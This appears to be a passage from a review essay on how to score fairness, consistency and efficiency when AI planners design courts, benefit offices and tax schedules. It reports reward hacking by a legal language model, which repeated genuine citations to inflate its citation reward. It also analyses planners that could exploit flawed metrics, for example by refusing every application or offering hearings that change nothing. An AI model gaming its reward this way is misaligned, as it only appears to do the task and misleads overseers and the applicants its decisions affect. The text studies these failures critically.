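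Replacing all the deciders with one language model does not guarantee consistency either. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) drew 500 hard questions from cases in which the judges had disagreed. Leading models sometimes named a different winner when given the same text again, even with the randomness setting at zero. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) selected 65 requests that a model had approved in some of four trials and refused in others. Over 34 further decisions on each request, 24 of the 65 still had an approval rate between 25% and 75%.

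These two measures of consistency can give conflicting results. An office that tosses a coin for every applicant satisfies Dwork's formula, because everyone has the same 50% chance, but it fails the other measure, because the same file submitted twice gets different decisions half the time. Neither measure can detect a shared mistake, since ten officers who follow the same wrong manual will agree every time.

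### Reversals on appeal

A reversal rate is the share of decisions that a higher body overturns, and it depends heavily on which decisions go into the denominator. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case about the procedure for ending disability benefits, the two sides offered reversal rates between 3.3% and 58.6% for the same system. The 58.6% figure covered only decisions that people had appealed after an internal review, while the 3.3% figure was an overall rate.

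The numerator doesn't count people who can't face or can't afford an appeal, or people who received a benefit by mistake, since they don't appeal decisions in their favour. A low rate may therefore mean that the decisions are good or that appealing is hard. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) has had a similar problem with a related figure, its "Appeal Rate". According to CEPEJ's *Meeting Report* (2026), a working group proposed renaming it so that nobody would mistake it for a measure of how well judges work.

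### Counting cases and days

For procedural economy, courts already have standard numbers. A glossary from CEPEJ (2020) defines two of them:

clearance rate = resolved cases ÷ incoming cases × 100

disposition time = pending cases at the end of the year ÷ cases resolved that year × 365

Suppose a court starts the year with 500 pending cases, receives 1,000 more and resolves 900, leaving 600 pending. Its clearance rate is 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%, so the backlog is growing, and its disposition time is 600 ÷ 900 × 365 = 243 days. In the United States, the National Center for State Courts advises courts to aim for a clearance rate of at least 100% in its guide *CourTools measure 2 clearance rates*.

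A case counts as resolved however it ends, even if the claimant drops it. Suppose 200 of those 900 claimants gave up because they were tired of waiting. If they had held on, the clearance rate would have been 70% and the disposition time 417 days, so the court's delays made it look better on both measures. A case that comes back after an appeal counts as new, so a court that decides a case badly and then decides it again gets credit for resolving two.

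CEPEJ describes disposition time as a theoretical estimate of how long a court would need to work through its pending cases. Despite the name, it doesn't measure how long cases actually take. The 600 cases could all have arrived last month, or they could be five-year-old disputes that nobody wants to handle. The European Commission nevertheless uses the number in its yearly comparison of national justice systems.

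Clearance rates and disposition times can point in different directions, as they did in Cyprus. *EU Justice Scoreboard 2026*, a University of Nicosia commentary on that comparison, reports that the disposition time for administrative cases at first instance rose from about 400 days in 2023 to nearly 800 in 2024. The clearance rate for civil, commercial and administrative cases combined looked encouraging. A planner rewarded for that combined rate would have had little reason to notice the longer disposition time for administrative cases.

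Designers can also measure the cost of each case or count its steps, such as forms and hearings. Unless these measures are adjusted for difficulty, an uncontested payment order counts as much as a dispute with twenty witnesses. Courts can correct for this by weighting each type of case by how much of a judge's time it usually takes. But cost per case covers only the institution's own spending. If an office stops helping applicants with its forms, its cost per case falls, and the applicants or their relatives do the work instead. Linna and Linna similarly point out that AI may save courts time but can also create extra work when people have to check and correct its output.

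Officials can play to all these targets, and litigants can exploit procedure itself, which *LegalSim* (2025) studies with software agents in simulated lawsuits.

### Adding errors to costs

None of the measures of speed and cost includes the harm of a wrong decision. The legal scholar Richard Posner proposed a formula that does, in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973). On this view, a good procedure minimises

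cost of errors + cost of administering the procedure

More hearings and evidence raise the cost of the procedure and usually lower the cost of errors. The institution should add safeguards until the next one would cost more than the errors it would prevent.

The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits and offered him a hearing only afterwards. The Court weighed the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the expense of more procedure. It also considered the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it. In numbers, which the Court did not use, a safeguard is worth having if

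reduction in the chance of error × harm of an error > cost of the safeguard

Suppose an early hearing costs $400 and cuts the chance of wrongly stopping a benefit from 8% to 3%. If a wrongful stop does $10,000 of harm, the hearing prevents $500 of expected harm and is worth holding. If the harm is $5,000, the hearing prevents only $250 and isn't worth holding. The Court decided that the later hearing was enough. Justice Brennan dissented, noting that the Eldridge family had lost their home and had their furniture repossessed after the payments stopped. Whether an early hearing is worth holding depends on the dollar value assigned to such harm. It also depends on which people's losses are counted, since wrong decisions may fall more on some groups than on others.

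The formula is a very good way to think about procedure, but it works much less well as a reward because its two halves become known at different times. An office knows each month what it spent. It learns of a wrongful refusal only if the person appeals and wins, perhaps two years later, and it may never learn of a wrongful approval. A planner that updates its rules every month is therefore trained mostly on spending.

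### Refusing every application

A hypothetical benefit office receives 1,000 applications a year, 600 of them from people who qualify. If it reviews each file carefully, it spends $300 per file, wrongly refuses 30 people and wrongly approves 20. It could instead refuse everyone by form letter, at $5 each. Each wrongful refusal does $5,000 of harm and each wrongful approval does $2,000. Only one in ten wrongly refused people wins an appeal before the planner's reward is calculated.

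| | Careful review | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of deciding | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 30 | 600 |
| Wrongly approved | 20 | 0 |
| True total cost | $490,000 | $3,005,000 |
| Total cost in the planner's data | $315,000 | $305,000 |

The true cost of refusing everyone is six times as high, but it looks like the better policy in the planner's data as long as fewer than 10.4% of the wrongful refusals are discovered.

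Refusing everyone scores even better on the other measures. Dwork and colleagues point out that a rule that gives everyone the same probabilities always satisfies their formula. Officers who must refuse every file never disagree. If the office began the year with a backlog of 500, it ends with none, at a clearance rate of 150% and a disposition time of zero days. Only the reversal rate would show a problem, and only if people appeal.

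This is a degenerate policy, a rule that scores well but that no designer would accept. Approving everyone would be just as consistent and as cheap to administer, and would provoke no appeals. Refusing everyone scores higher once the reward also subtracts the benefits the office pays out, as a budget-minded designer might want.

Designers would notice a planner that refused everybody, but a milder rule, such as refusing every file with a missing document, would be harder to spot. That rule treats all incomplete files alike and saves the staff a phone call. It does the most harm to people who are bad at paperwork, who may therefore also be less likely to appeal.

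### Being heard

All these numbers measure decisions and their cost. People also care how an institution reached its decision, even when they lose. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on this concern, called procedural justice. It cites the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who held that a fair procedure gives all parties a hearing before a decision is made. Leventhal and his co-authors listed six criteria for such a procedure: consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, ethicality and representativeness, which is whether the procedure takes into account the views of the people affected.

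The measures above cover consistency, and reversal rates give limited evidence of accuracy and correctability. Giving people a hearing counts only as an expense. A planner rewarded for lower cost per case will cut hearings unless they prevent enough visible errors to offset their cost.

An experiment published by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in 1990 suggests that people value being heard even when it can't affect the result. An experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the target was decided, some could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say.

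A designer could try to include this through satisfaction surveys, which many courts already run, but the same experiment shows the danger. If people are somewhat happier after a hearing that can't affect the decision, a planner rewarded for satisfaction may well offer such hearings, because they are cheap and never require the office to change a decision. Simulated applicants also mind being ignored only if the designer has already given them that preference.

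### Rewards built from past judgments

Researchers have recently trained language models using numeric rewards for legal decisions. Most of this work predicts or explains judgments in individual cases rather than designing procedures, but it shows what such rewards look like in practice.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models to predict outcomes in Chinese criminal cases. Their reward is

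*R* = 0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

Legal accuracy compares the model's statutes, charge and sentence with those of the real court. The sentence part is exp(−3 × relative error), so a prediction of 18 months when the court gave 24 scores 0.47. Structure rewards the model for writing out four steps of reasoning, each long enough. Consistency averages three checks: whether the facts fit the statutes, the statutes fit the charge, and the charge fits the sentence.

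The last of these checks compares the predicted sentence with the usual sentences for that charge. Suppose thefts get 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A predicted sentence of 12 months then gets the maximum score of 1, and one of 24 months scores only 0.14, even if the theft was unusually serious and the real court gave 24. The check rewards typical sentences, but consistency also requires treating unlike cases differently.

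The harm here was small. The check carries one sixteenth of the total weight, and the accuracy term rewards sentences close to the real one. Removing all three consistency checks lowered one model's sentencing accuracy score from 0.536 to 0.481. Kang and colleagues also tested for the missing half of consistency. Their legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, and checked whether the model's answer moved in the right direction. It did in 83% of cases, up from 61% before the reinforcement learning. This tests consistency better than most of the measures above, but it needs lawyers to edit the cases.

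But accuracy here means agreement with past judges, so a model that copies them earns the full reward even if they were too harsh on some kinds of defendant. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain historical biases.

Other rewards rely on a grader. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) had a second language model score each answer for logic and legal validity. *LegalEvolver* (2026) added rewards from a grading rubric to those for the correct statute, charge and prison term. Removing the rubric lowered its results by only 1.2 to 1.9 points. In India, *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on feedback from AI, and it did worse than models trained simply to imitate examples.

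How far such graders agree with people is uncertain. In *LegalWorld*, Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated Chinese civil lawsuits from the first consultation to the appeal, and had both a language model and 217 people with legal backgrounds rate them. On a ten-point scale, 64.4% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the average human score stayed close to 9 for every stage and role.

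Even a reward with a factual basis can mislead. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, rewarded a model for the share of its legal citations that were genuine. During training this share rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's score for applying the right law rose only from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat real citations, which raises the share without removing invented ones. An answer with one real and one invented citation scores 0.5, but citing the real statute ten times raises the score to 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. The average answer went from about 3 citations to more than 12. When Hu and colleagues switched the citation reward off once a separate test score had stopped improving, answers averaged about 4 citations and the score for applying the right law rose to 0.681.

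### Using a formal verifier as the judge

A formal verifier, a program that checks by logic whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules, could help catch errors sooner. If the conditions for a benefit are precise enough to write as code, the verifier can flag the refusal of a qualified applicant without waiting for an appeal, so a system that refused everyone would get a very low score.

Heydari and Leowald propose to train legal AI by having a language model translate a statute into a formal program, which a small checker then tests. The program gets full marks if it is well formed and passes its tests, partial credit if it is well formed but fails them, and nothing otherwise. The tests come from legal commentaries and worked examples. There is some evidence that writing law as code finds real mistakes. Catala, the programming language their proposal builds on, helped uncover a bug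 in the software that calculates family benefits in France.

Heydari and Leowald argue that a model can't game such a reward, because the verifier never rewards what it cannot certify. This is true only relative to the formal version of the law. For example, under the German rule for deadlines, a one-month period that starts with an event on 8 June normally ends on 8 July. The checker proves, among other things, that a deadline never falls before the event that triggered it. A program that always gave a date one day late, in this case 9 July, would pass that check, and a lawyer who relied on it would miss the deadline. Only a good set of worked examples would catch the error. Heydari and Leowald call the distance between the law and its formal version the specification gap, and accept that their design does not close it. They have not yet benchmarked the design against other systems.

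The verifier can check less when the standard is vaguer. When a US court considers whether Congress may regulate an activity as part of interstate commerce, it may have to weigh five factors, one of which is whether the activity is economic. The verifier can confirm that an argument addresses all five in the right order, but not that its answers are sensible, so a model can earn this part of the reward with a complete but badly judged argument.

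Two related systems use solvers to reach decisions rather than to train models. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), language models extract the facts of a case and a solver then determines which criminal statute applies. If the models get a fact wrong, the solver can choose the wrong statute even though its reasoning is valid. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) works on financial cases in which a violation is already known. If its solver finds no violation, the system rewrites its encoding of the law until the solver does. That may be a reasonable way to repair a faulty translation, but rewarding the translator for the expected answer would teach it to produce whatever version of the law gives that answer.

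Agencies also owe people an explanation of their decisions, and that explanation may be legally inadequate even when the decision is correct. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) found no system combining language models with formal logic that had been built to check whether an explanation is legally adequate.

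## Can one score satisfy several ideas of fairness, and who sets the weights?

A court can treat like cases alike and still make most of its mistakes at one group's expense. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported such a pattern in COMPAS, a program that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Both claims were true, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a tool that meets Northpointe's standard of fairness will usually fail ProPublica's.

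### Deriving the conflict

The proof needs four quantities, which can differ between groups:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

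In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong labels, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

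| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label in group A as in group B. The designer can remove this gap only by creating another. If group B's false positive rate is raised to 40% to match group A's, and the false negative rate stays at 40%, the tool wrongly labels 280 people in group B and the positive predictive value (PPV) there falls to 39%. A judge would then have good reason to take the same label less seriously for group B. If the designer instead keeps the PPV at 60% and cuts group A's false positive rate to 17%, the tool misses 74% of group A's reoffenders.

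Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They set three conditions. Of the people in each group with a score of, for example, 30%, 30% should reoffend. The average score of those who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who don't. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it applies to human judges too.

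### What the result leaves open

Neither proof shows which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova notes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The proofs also don't show that the conflict is always large.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that in practice it is often possible to meet all three criteria, because few people insist on exact equality. They counted the combinations of error rates and PPV that satisfy all three, on a grid of possible values. With no gap allowed between groups, 3,640 combinations qualified, all with equal base rates. With a gap of up to ten percentage points allowed on each criterion, 199,314 qualified. Many still qualified with a five-point gap, provided that base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

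They also tested real datasets and usually found a selection of people that met the criteria. They searched using the true outcomes, so they showed that a fair selection existed, but not that anyone could have found it before the outcomes were known. Sometimes no such selection existed, as in a Ukrainian exam where the base rates were only 4% for girls and 11% for boys. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) give a practical method in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. It adjusts a model's decisions afterwards to meet three conflicting criteria approximately, and they report little loss of performance.

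Whether a small gap is acceptable also depends on how people measure it. If the tool above improves to a PPV of 0.9, the false positive rates fall to 6.7% and 2.9%, a gap within a tolerance of five points. But group A's rate is still 2.3 times group B's, and ProPublica's complaint was about a ratio. As long as PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the identity fixes that ratio at any PPV below 1.

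Better data can make predictions more accurate and correct the base rates. Risk tools usually count new arrests, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing rather than behaviour. But *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that disparities between subgroups can remain large in the worst case even with perfectly clean and consistent data, because a learner sees only a sample of it.

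Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness while the two groups' data differ, because the model will always violate some further criterion. Their standard is demanding because it counts any statistical difference between the groups, including those nobody would complain about. They also show that the worst remaining violation shrinks as designers add well-chosen criteria.

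All of this takes people's behaviour as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) lets people respond to the rules, as they do in a machine-designed institution. An agency can then raise or lower the stakes for one group, such as the size of a fine, until both groups comply at the same rate. Equal base rates remove the conflict, but the same decision may now have heavier consequences for a member of one group than for a member of the other. Some institutions do this openly, for example by scaling fines to income. A planner rewarded for equal error rates and equal PPV might find the same solution without being told to, and the unequal stakes would not show up in either measure.

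### Combining fairness and efficiency in one reward

Fairness can also conflict with efficiency, though how much accuracy is lost depends on the fairness criterion. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reviews evidence that equalising error rates often reduces accuracy only slightly. Giving both groups the same share of high-risk labels reduces it more. The two groups' overall error rates must then add up to at least the gap in base rates, which is 20 points in the example above.

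For institutions that divide coins, suppose a planner can choose between three rules for a fund with four members.

| Rule | Total | Poorest | Total + 10 × poorest | Total + 11 × poorest | Total × poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 80 | 2 | 100 | 102 | 160 |
| Middle | 56 | 4 | 96 | 100 | 224 |
| Equal | 28 | 7 | 98 | 105 | 196 |

A weighted sum never selects the middle rule, because that rule beats growth only if the weight on the poorest member is above 12 and beats equal shares only if the weight is below 9.3. On a graph of the total against the poorest member's coins, the middle rule lies below the straight line joining the other two, and a weighted sum can't select a point there. Raising the weight from 0 to 10 changes nothing, but at 11 the planner switches to equal shares and the total falls by 52 coins.

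*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) reports the same problem in a game where a submarine collects treasure and the more valuable treasures lie farther away. Ten trade-offs between value and time were optimal. Across 11 weightings, a learner that used weighted sums found only two of them, the nearest treasure and the farthest.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes an alternative, the Chebyshev score. This takes a rule's shortfall from the best value of each measure, here 80 and 7, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and keeps the larger result. The rule with the lowest score wins. With weights of 1 and 10, growth scores 50, equal shares 52 and the middle rule 30, so the middle rule wins. In the submarine game, though, this method found only one more trade-off than the weighted sum.

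One defence of the weighted sum is that the planner could mix rules. If it used growth in 55% of rounds and equal shares in the rest, the total would average 56.6 and the poorest member would average 4.25, both higher than under the middle rule. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that such mixtures can fill the gaps that weighted sums leave, but adds that patients would probably object if a doctor chose their medicine at random. People might accept a lottery over small daily payments, but they would be very unlikely to accept one over tax schedules.

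Multiplying the total by the poorest member's coins selects the middle rule. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight, but multiplication still fixes one. Like the Nash product, it treats equal percentage changes in the two quantities as equally important, whether or not anyone thinks that is fair.

With a hard constraint, the designer tells the planner to maximise the total while leaving nobody below 4 coins. This also selects the middle rule, and the four members can debate a floor of 4 coins much more easily than a weight of 10.4. But if they raise the floor to 5, only equal shares qualify and the total halves. The planner also earns no extra reward for lifting the poorest member above the floor.

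Strict priority ranks the goals. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that maximise one reward and then use the next only to choose among the policies that are best on the first. If the first goal is to help the poorest member as much as possible, the planner chooses equal shares, as it would under maximin. Strict priority suits goals that override others, such as never punishing someone without a hearing. It suits fairness and efficiency less well, because exact ties are rare, so the lower goal would seldom affect the choice.

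The last option is to let people choose from a set of the best trade-offs, as the developers of the climate model did. In the submarine game, a method that kept the two goals separate throughout training found nine of the ten best trade-offs. Keeping goals separate also makes decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has broken a vase. With a single score, its engineers learn only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate scores, they can see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and can decide whether the robot's priorities were wrong. But the submarine game method stores a value for every situation and action, and Shah and Jeewa couldn't use it in a larger game.

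Sometimes the goals hardly conflict. Oin and colleagues rewarded a planner only for the average resources of a simulated population and measured inequality separately, using the Gini coefficient. On one type of network, nearly everyone ended up cooperating and the Gini was about 0.3, compared with about 0.65 under proportional shares. But agents who ran out of resources in this game could no longer contribute, so poverty directly reduced the planner's reward. The same reward would protect the poorest members much less in an institution that can prosper without them.

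### How units change weights

A weight sets how much one unit of a measure counts, so changing the unit changes the effective weight. With a weight of 10 on the poorest member, the planner in the table chooses growth. If a programmer replaces the total with the average per member, the first term shrinks to a quarter of its former size. The weight on the poorest member is then effectively 40, and equal shares win by 77 to 40. The change can look harmless because the total and the average always rank outcomes in the same order.

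Designers often try to avoid this by rescaling every measure to run from 0 to 1. If the worst of the three rules on each measure scores 0 and the best scores 1, and both measures count equally, growth and equal shares tie. Adding a fourth rule with a total of 10 coins and nothing for the poorest member stretches both scales, and growth then wins, even though nobody would choose the fourth rule.

Careful scaling can also help. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains AI search agents on the quality of their answers plus a bonus for finding relevant material. Both measures run from 0 to 1 and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always scores higher than a worthless one. If the bonus instead counted documents at the same weight, a worthless answer with five documents would outscore a perfect answer with none.

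### Who should choose?

The strongest argument for leaving weights to experts is that weights are hard to understand. A citizen who asks for "a bit more fairness" can't know that a weight of 10 has no effect while a weight of 11 changes the whole outcome. Experts can also catch mistakes like the one with the average. In practice, engineers often set the weights by default, as Kumar and colleagues did when they used 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in their rulebook score.

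Hayes and colleagues think that having engineers write a single reward gives them power that belongs to others. The engineers have to guess what the real decision-makers want. They usually adjust the reward until the result looks acceptable, but there may be a much better policy that they never tried.

The argument for having elected bodies set the weights is that the weights decide who loses. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, farmers want a reservoir full for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want it low enough to prevent floods. Technical knowledge can't settle how much flood risk a harvest is worth, and a council at least answers to both groups. In *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, a 2026 opinion piece from United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala also wants a named regulator with the power to withdraw an automated market mechanism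 after launch.

Elected bodies are slow, however, and they often reach agreement through vague wording. Two parties can both vote for "fair and efficient" procedures and mean different things by the phrase. They may find it much harder to agree on a specific number, such as 10.4.

Participants have a claim to choose the weights because they live with the results, and some experiments with machine-designed rules have let them vote. If the four members of the fund vote on the weight, they can never get the middle rule, even if all four prefer it. It would be better to let them vote on the rules themselves, though a majority could still choose a rule that exploits the minority. Voters may also disagree about what fairness means. Dai and Xiao cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour reward in proportion to contribution, while people from collectivist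 cultures put more emphasis on equality and need. They would keep conflicting measures separate, with a stated tolerance for each, so that no group's idea of fairness disappears from the evaluation.

### Can a number carry a value at all?

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences and utility functions contain too little information to represent what people value, because they record what someone chose but not why. A person who keeps scrolling may be enjoying a friend's company or may be addicted, but both look like a preference for scrolling. The information loses more of its meaning as it moves up through institutions. A wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a company and then "quarterly revenue" for a market.

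Reasons matter most when people disagree. Some people defend free speech because it helps a society find the truth, and others want limits because they put dignity and safety first. They can examine each other's reasons and may change their minds. A ranking shows only that they order the same two values differently. In the fund, a low weight on the poorest member might come from a belief that hard work deserves its reward or from fear of a powerful rich member. The planner would treat both cases alike, although most people would want to respect the belief and protect the person who was afraid.

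Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which keep the reasons for a value and its links to other values. In one early version, a language model interviews people about difficult choices and asks what they pay attention to when making them. The interviews draw out considerations such as kindness or support rather than political slogans.

The usual reply is that institutions make trade-offs anyway. A benefit office that spends $300 on each file, when $600 would prevent more mistakes, has already put an upper limit on the value of preventing those mistakes. The limit exists even if the office refuses to write it down, but then the public can't criticise it. *Scalar reward is not enough* quotes David Silver and co-authors as saying that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

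This reply answers anyone who thinks an institution can avoid trade-offs, but it doesn't show that one fixed exchange rate suits every case. A judge can weigh cost against accuracy differently in two cases and give reasons that a higher court can review. A planner trained on a weighted sum applies the same rate everywhere, including in cases nobody considered when choosing it. So the objection is more serious for a planner than for an official who uses numbers as one consideration among several.

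Thick models don't yet solve this problem. Edelman and colleagues describe them as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. And an office that understood exactly why people want to be heard would still have to decide how many hearings to pay for.

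## What did tax planners rewarded for equality and output learn?

Most research on machine-designed taxes builds on the AI Economist, the planner that Zheng and colleagues trained on two of the scores described above. They used the same number to train the planner and to judge it, which makes it the clearest case of a difficulty that affects the whole field.

### The simulated economy

Zheng and colleagues call their economy Gather-Trade-Build. It has four workers on a 25-by-25 grid, or ten on a larger one. A house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which never changes. Building a house takes ten times as much labour as taking a step. Without being assigned roles, the least skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

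Each run of the simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 time steps each. At the start of every year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The planner's inputs include what workers own but not how skilled they are.

The alternative to equality times productivity was a reward equal to the average of the workers' utilities (coins after diminishing returns, minus labour), with weights inversely proportional to income. Zheng and colleagues call this score utilitarian, although an ordinary utilitarian would give everyone the same weight. Suppose three workers have 50 coins each and a fourth has 1,000. Leaving labour aside, the score is 29.0. If the fourth worker's coins double to 2,000 and the others keep theirs, the score falls to 28.6, because that worker's weight halves while their utility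 less than doubles. The score therefore fails the free-gain test, which equality times productivity narrowly passes.

The planner had three rivals. One was a free market without taxes, and another was a version of the 2018 US federal schedule, whose rates rise from 10% to 37%. The third was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

rate = (1 − *G*) ÷ (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

*G* is the value the designer places on an extra coin for people above a given income, compared with an extra coin for the average person. *a* is high when many people earn about that income and few earn more, so that a higher rate there would discourage many people and collect little. The elasticity, *e*, measures how strongly incomes respond when people keep a larger share of what they earn. With *G* at 0.4 and *a* at 2, the tax rate is 26% if the elasticity is 0.87 and 9% if it is 3.

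A standard regression on the simulated workers' incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula scored best when Zheng and colleagues used a value of about 3. They attribute much of the gap to trade. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In Gather-Trade-Build, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the best builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income even though neither earned enough to pay the higher rate.

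Before using the full economy, Zheng and colleagues tested the planner in a much simpler one, where 100 workers each chose their hours once and never traded. Economic theory gives the best tax schedule for that case, and the planner found nearly the same one. This is good evidence that the training method works.

### How far ahead was the planner?

The planner beat the Saez formula on both rewards:

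| Reward | Lead with four workers | Lead with ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Income-weighted utility | over 8% | over 2% |
| Equality × productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

These figures are for an open map. The planner had the highest average score in all six combinations of map and workers, though in one of them its lead over the US federal schedule on equality times productivity could have been due to chance.

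Zheng and colleagues gave the Saez formula an advantage by searching for the elasticity that produced its best score on each reward. In their first version of the work, from 2020, they had estimated the elasticity from recent incomes and reported a 16% lead over the formula on equality times productivity. Better tuning of the formula may explain part of the drop to 12%, although other details of the simulation changed too. But Saez derived the formula for a different goal, maximising a weighted sum of utilities, which may partly explain its larger deficit on equality times productivity.

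The 8% rise is also harder to interpret than it looks, because utility has no natural zero. Adding 100 to everyone's utility would not change anyone's behaviour or the ranking of the schedules, but it would turn a rise from 100 to 108 into a rise from 200 to 208, which is 4%. Equality times productivity avoids this problem because it is measured in coins, which have a natural zero.

### A schedule with a hump in the middle

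The learned schedule in the four-worker economy had its highest marginal rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. It was therefore neither progressive, with rates that rise with income, nor regressive, with rates that fall.

This shape has some logic, because it raises a lot of money from top earners without discouraging them from working. Suppose the rate is 60% between 39 and 160 coins and 10% everywhere else. A worker who earns 300 coins pays 90.5 in tax, most of it on the middle slice, but keeps 90% of the next coin and so has good reason to keep building. A worker who earns 100 coins pays 40.5 and keeps only 40% of the next coin. The drawback is that the middling earner pays a larger share of income than the rich one, at least before the government shares out the revenue.

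Transfers from the most skilled worker to the others were 46% larger under the learned tax schedule than under the rival ones, and the least skilled workers earned 9% more from trading. Large transfers from the top are expected when the reward is equality times productivity, because that score gives no weight to the richest worker's coins.

Zheng and colleagues say that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules. A finance minister could hardly defend a tax rate that nobody can explain. With ten workers, the two rewards produced different schedules. On a map split by water, the rates also depended on which workers lived on the half with more resources. Zheng and colleagues regard these differences as evidence that the method adapts to its circumstances, but each planner may instead have fitted its rates to the quirks of one map. Trying a schedule on a map the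 planner had not trained on would test this.

Tacchetti and colleagues, whose co-author David Parkes also worked on the AI Economist, criticise its tax rates. They describe marginal rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes, and doubt that voters would accept them. Zheng and colleagues report that rates stayed low outside three of the seven brackets, which is hard to reconcile with this description unless "low" means only relatively low. A high rate on low incomes is less harsh in the simulation than in most countries, because a poor worker gets an equal share of all the revenue and usually receives more than they paid, though at a rate of 80% they keep only a fifth of each coin they earn.

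### Winning on one's own score

Whether the US federal or the Saez tax schedule is better can depend on the score used, even when the rules of the economy are the same. The Saez schedule scored higher on income-weighted utility in every setting, but the federal schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

The AI Economist came first on both scores, but Zheng and colleagues trained a separate planner for each score and compared it with its rivals on that same score. The results are averages over the last 3,000 episodes of training. Winning this way is evidence that the search was effective, but it can't show that the score captures what people want from a tax system, because a planner trained on a bad score should win on that score too. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues also tried sharing all income equally, which produced very low output but nearly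 perfect equality, so the policy would have scored very well if equality had been the only measure.

Rawat calls the tax result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking depends on the welfare function and workers can respond only in ways the simulation allows. A stronger test would use a measure not used in training, such as the utility of the worst-off worker, or would train the planner on one reward and score it on the other.

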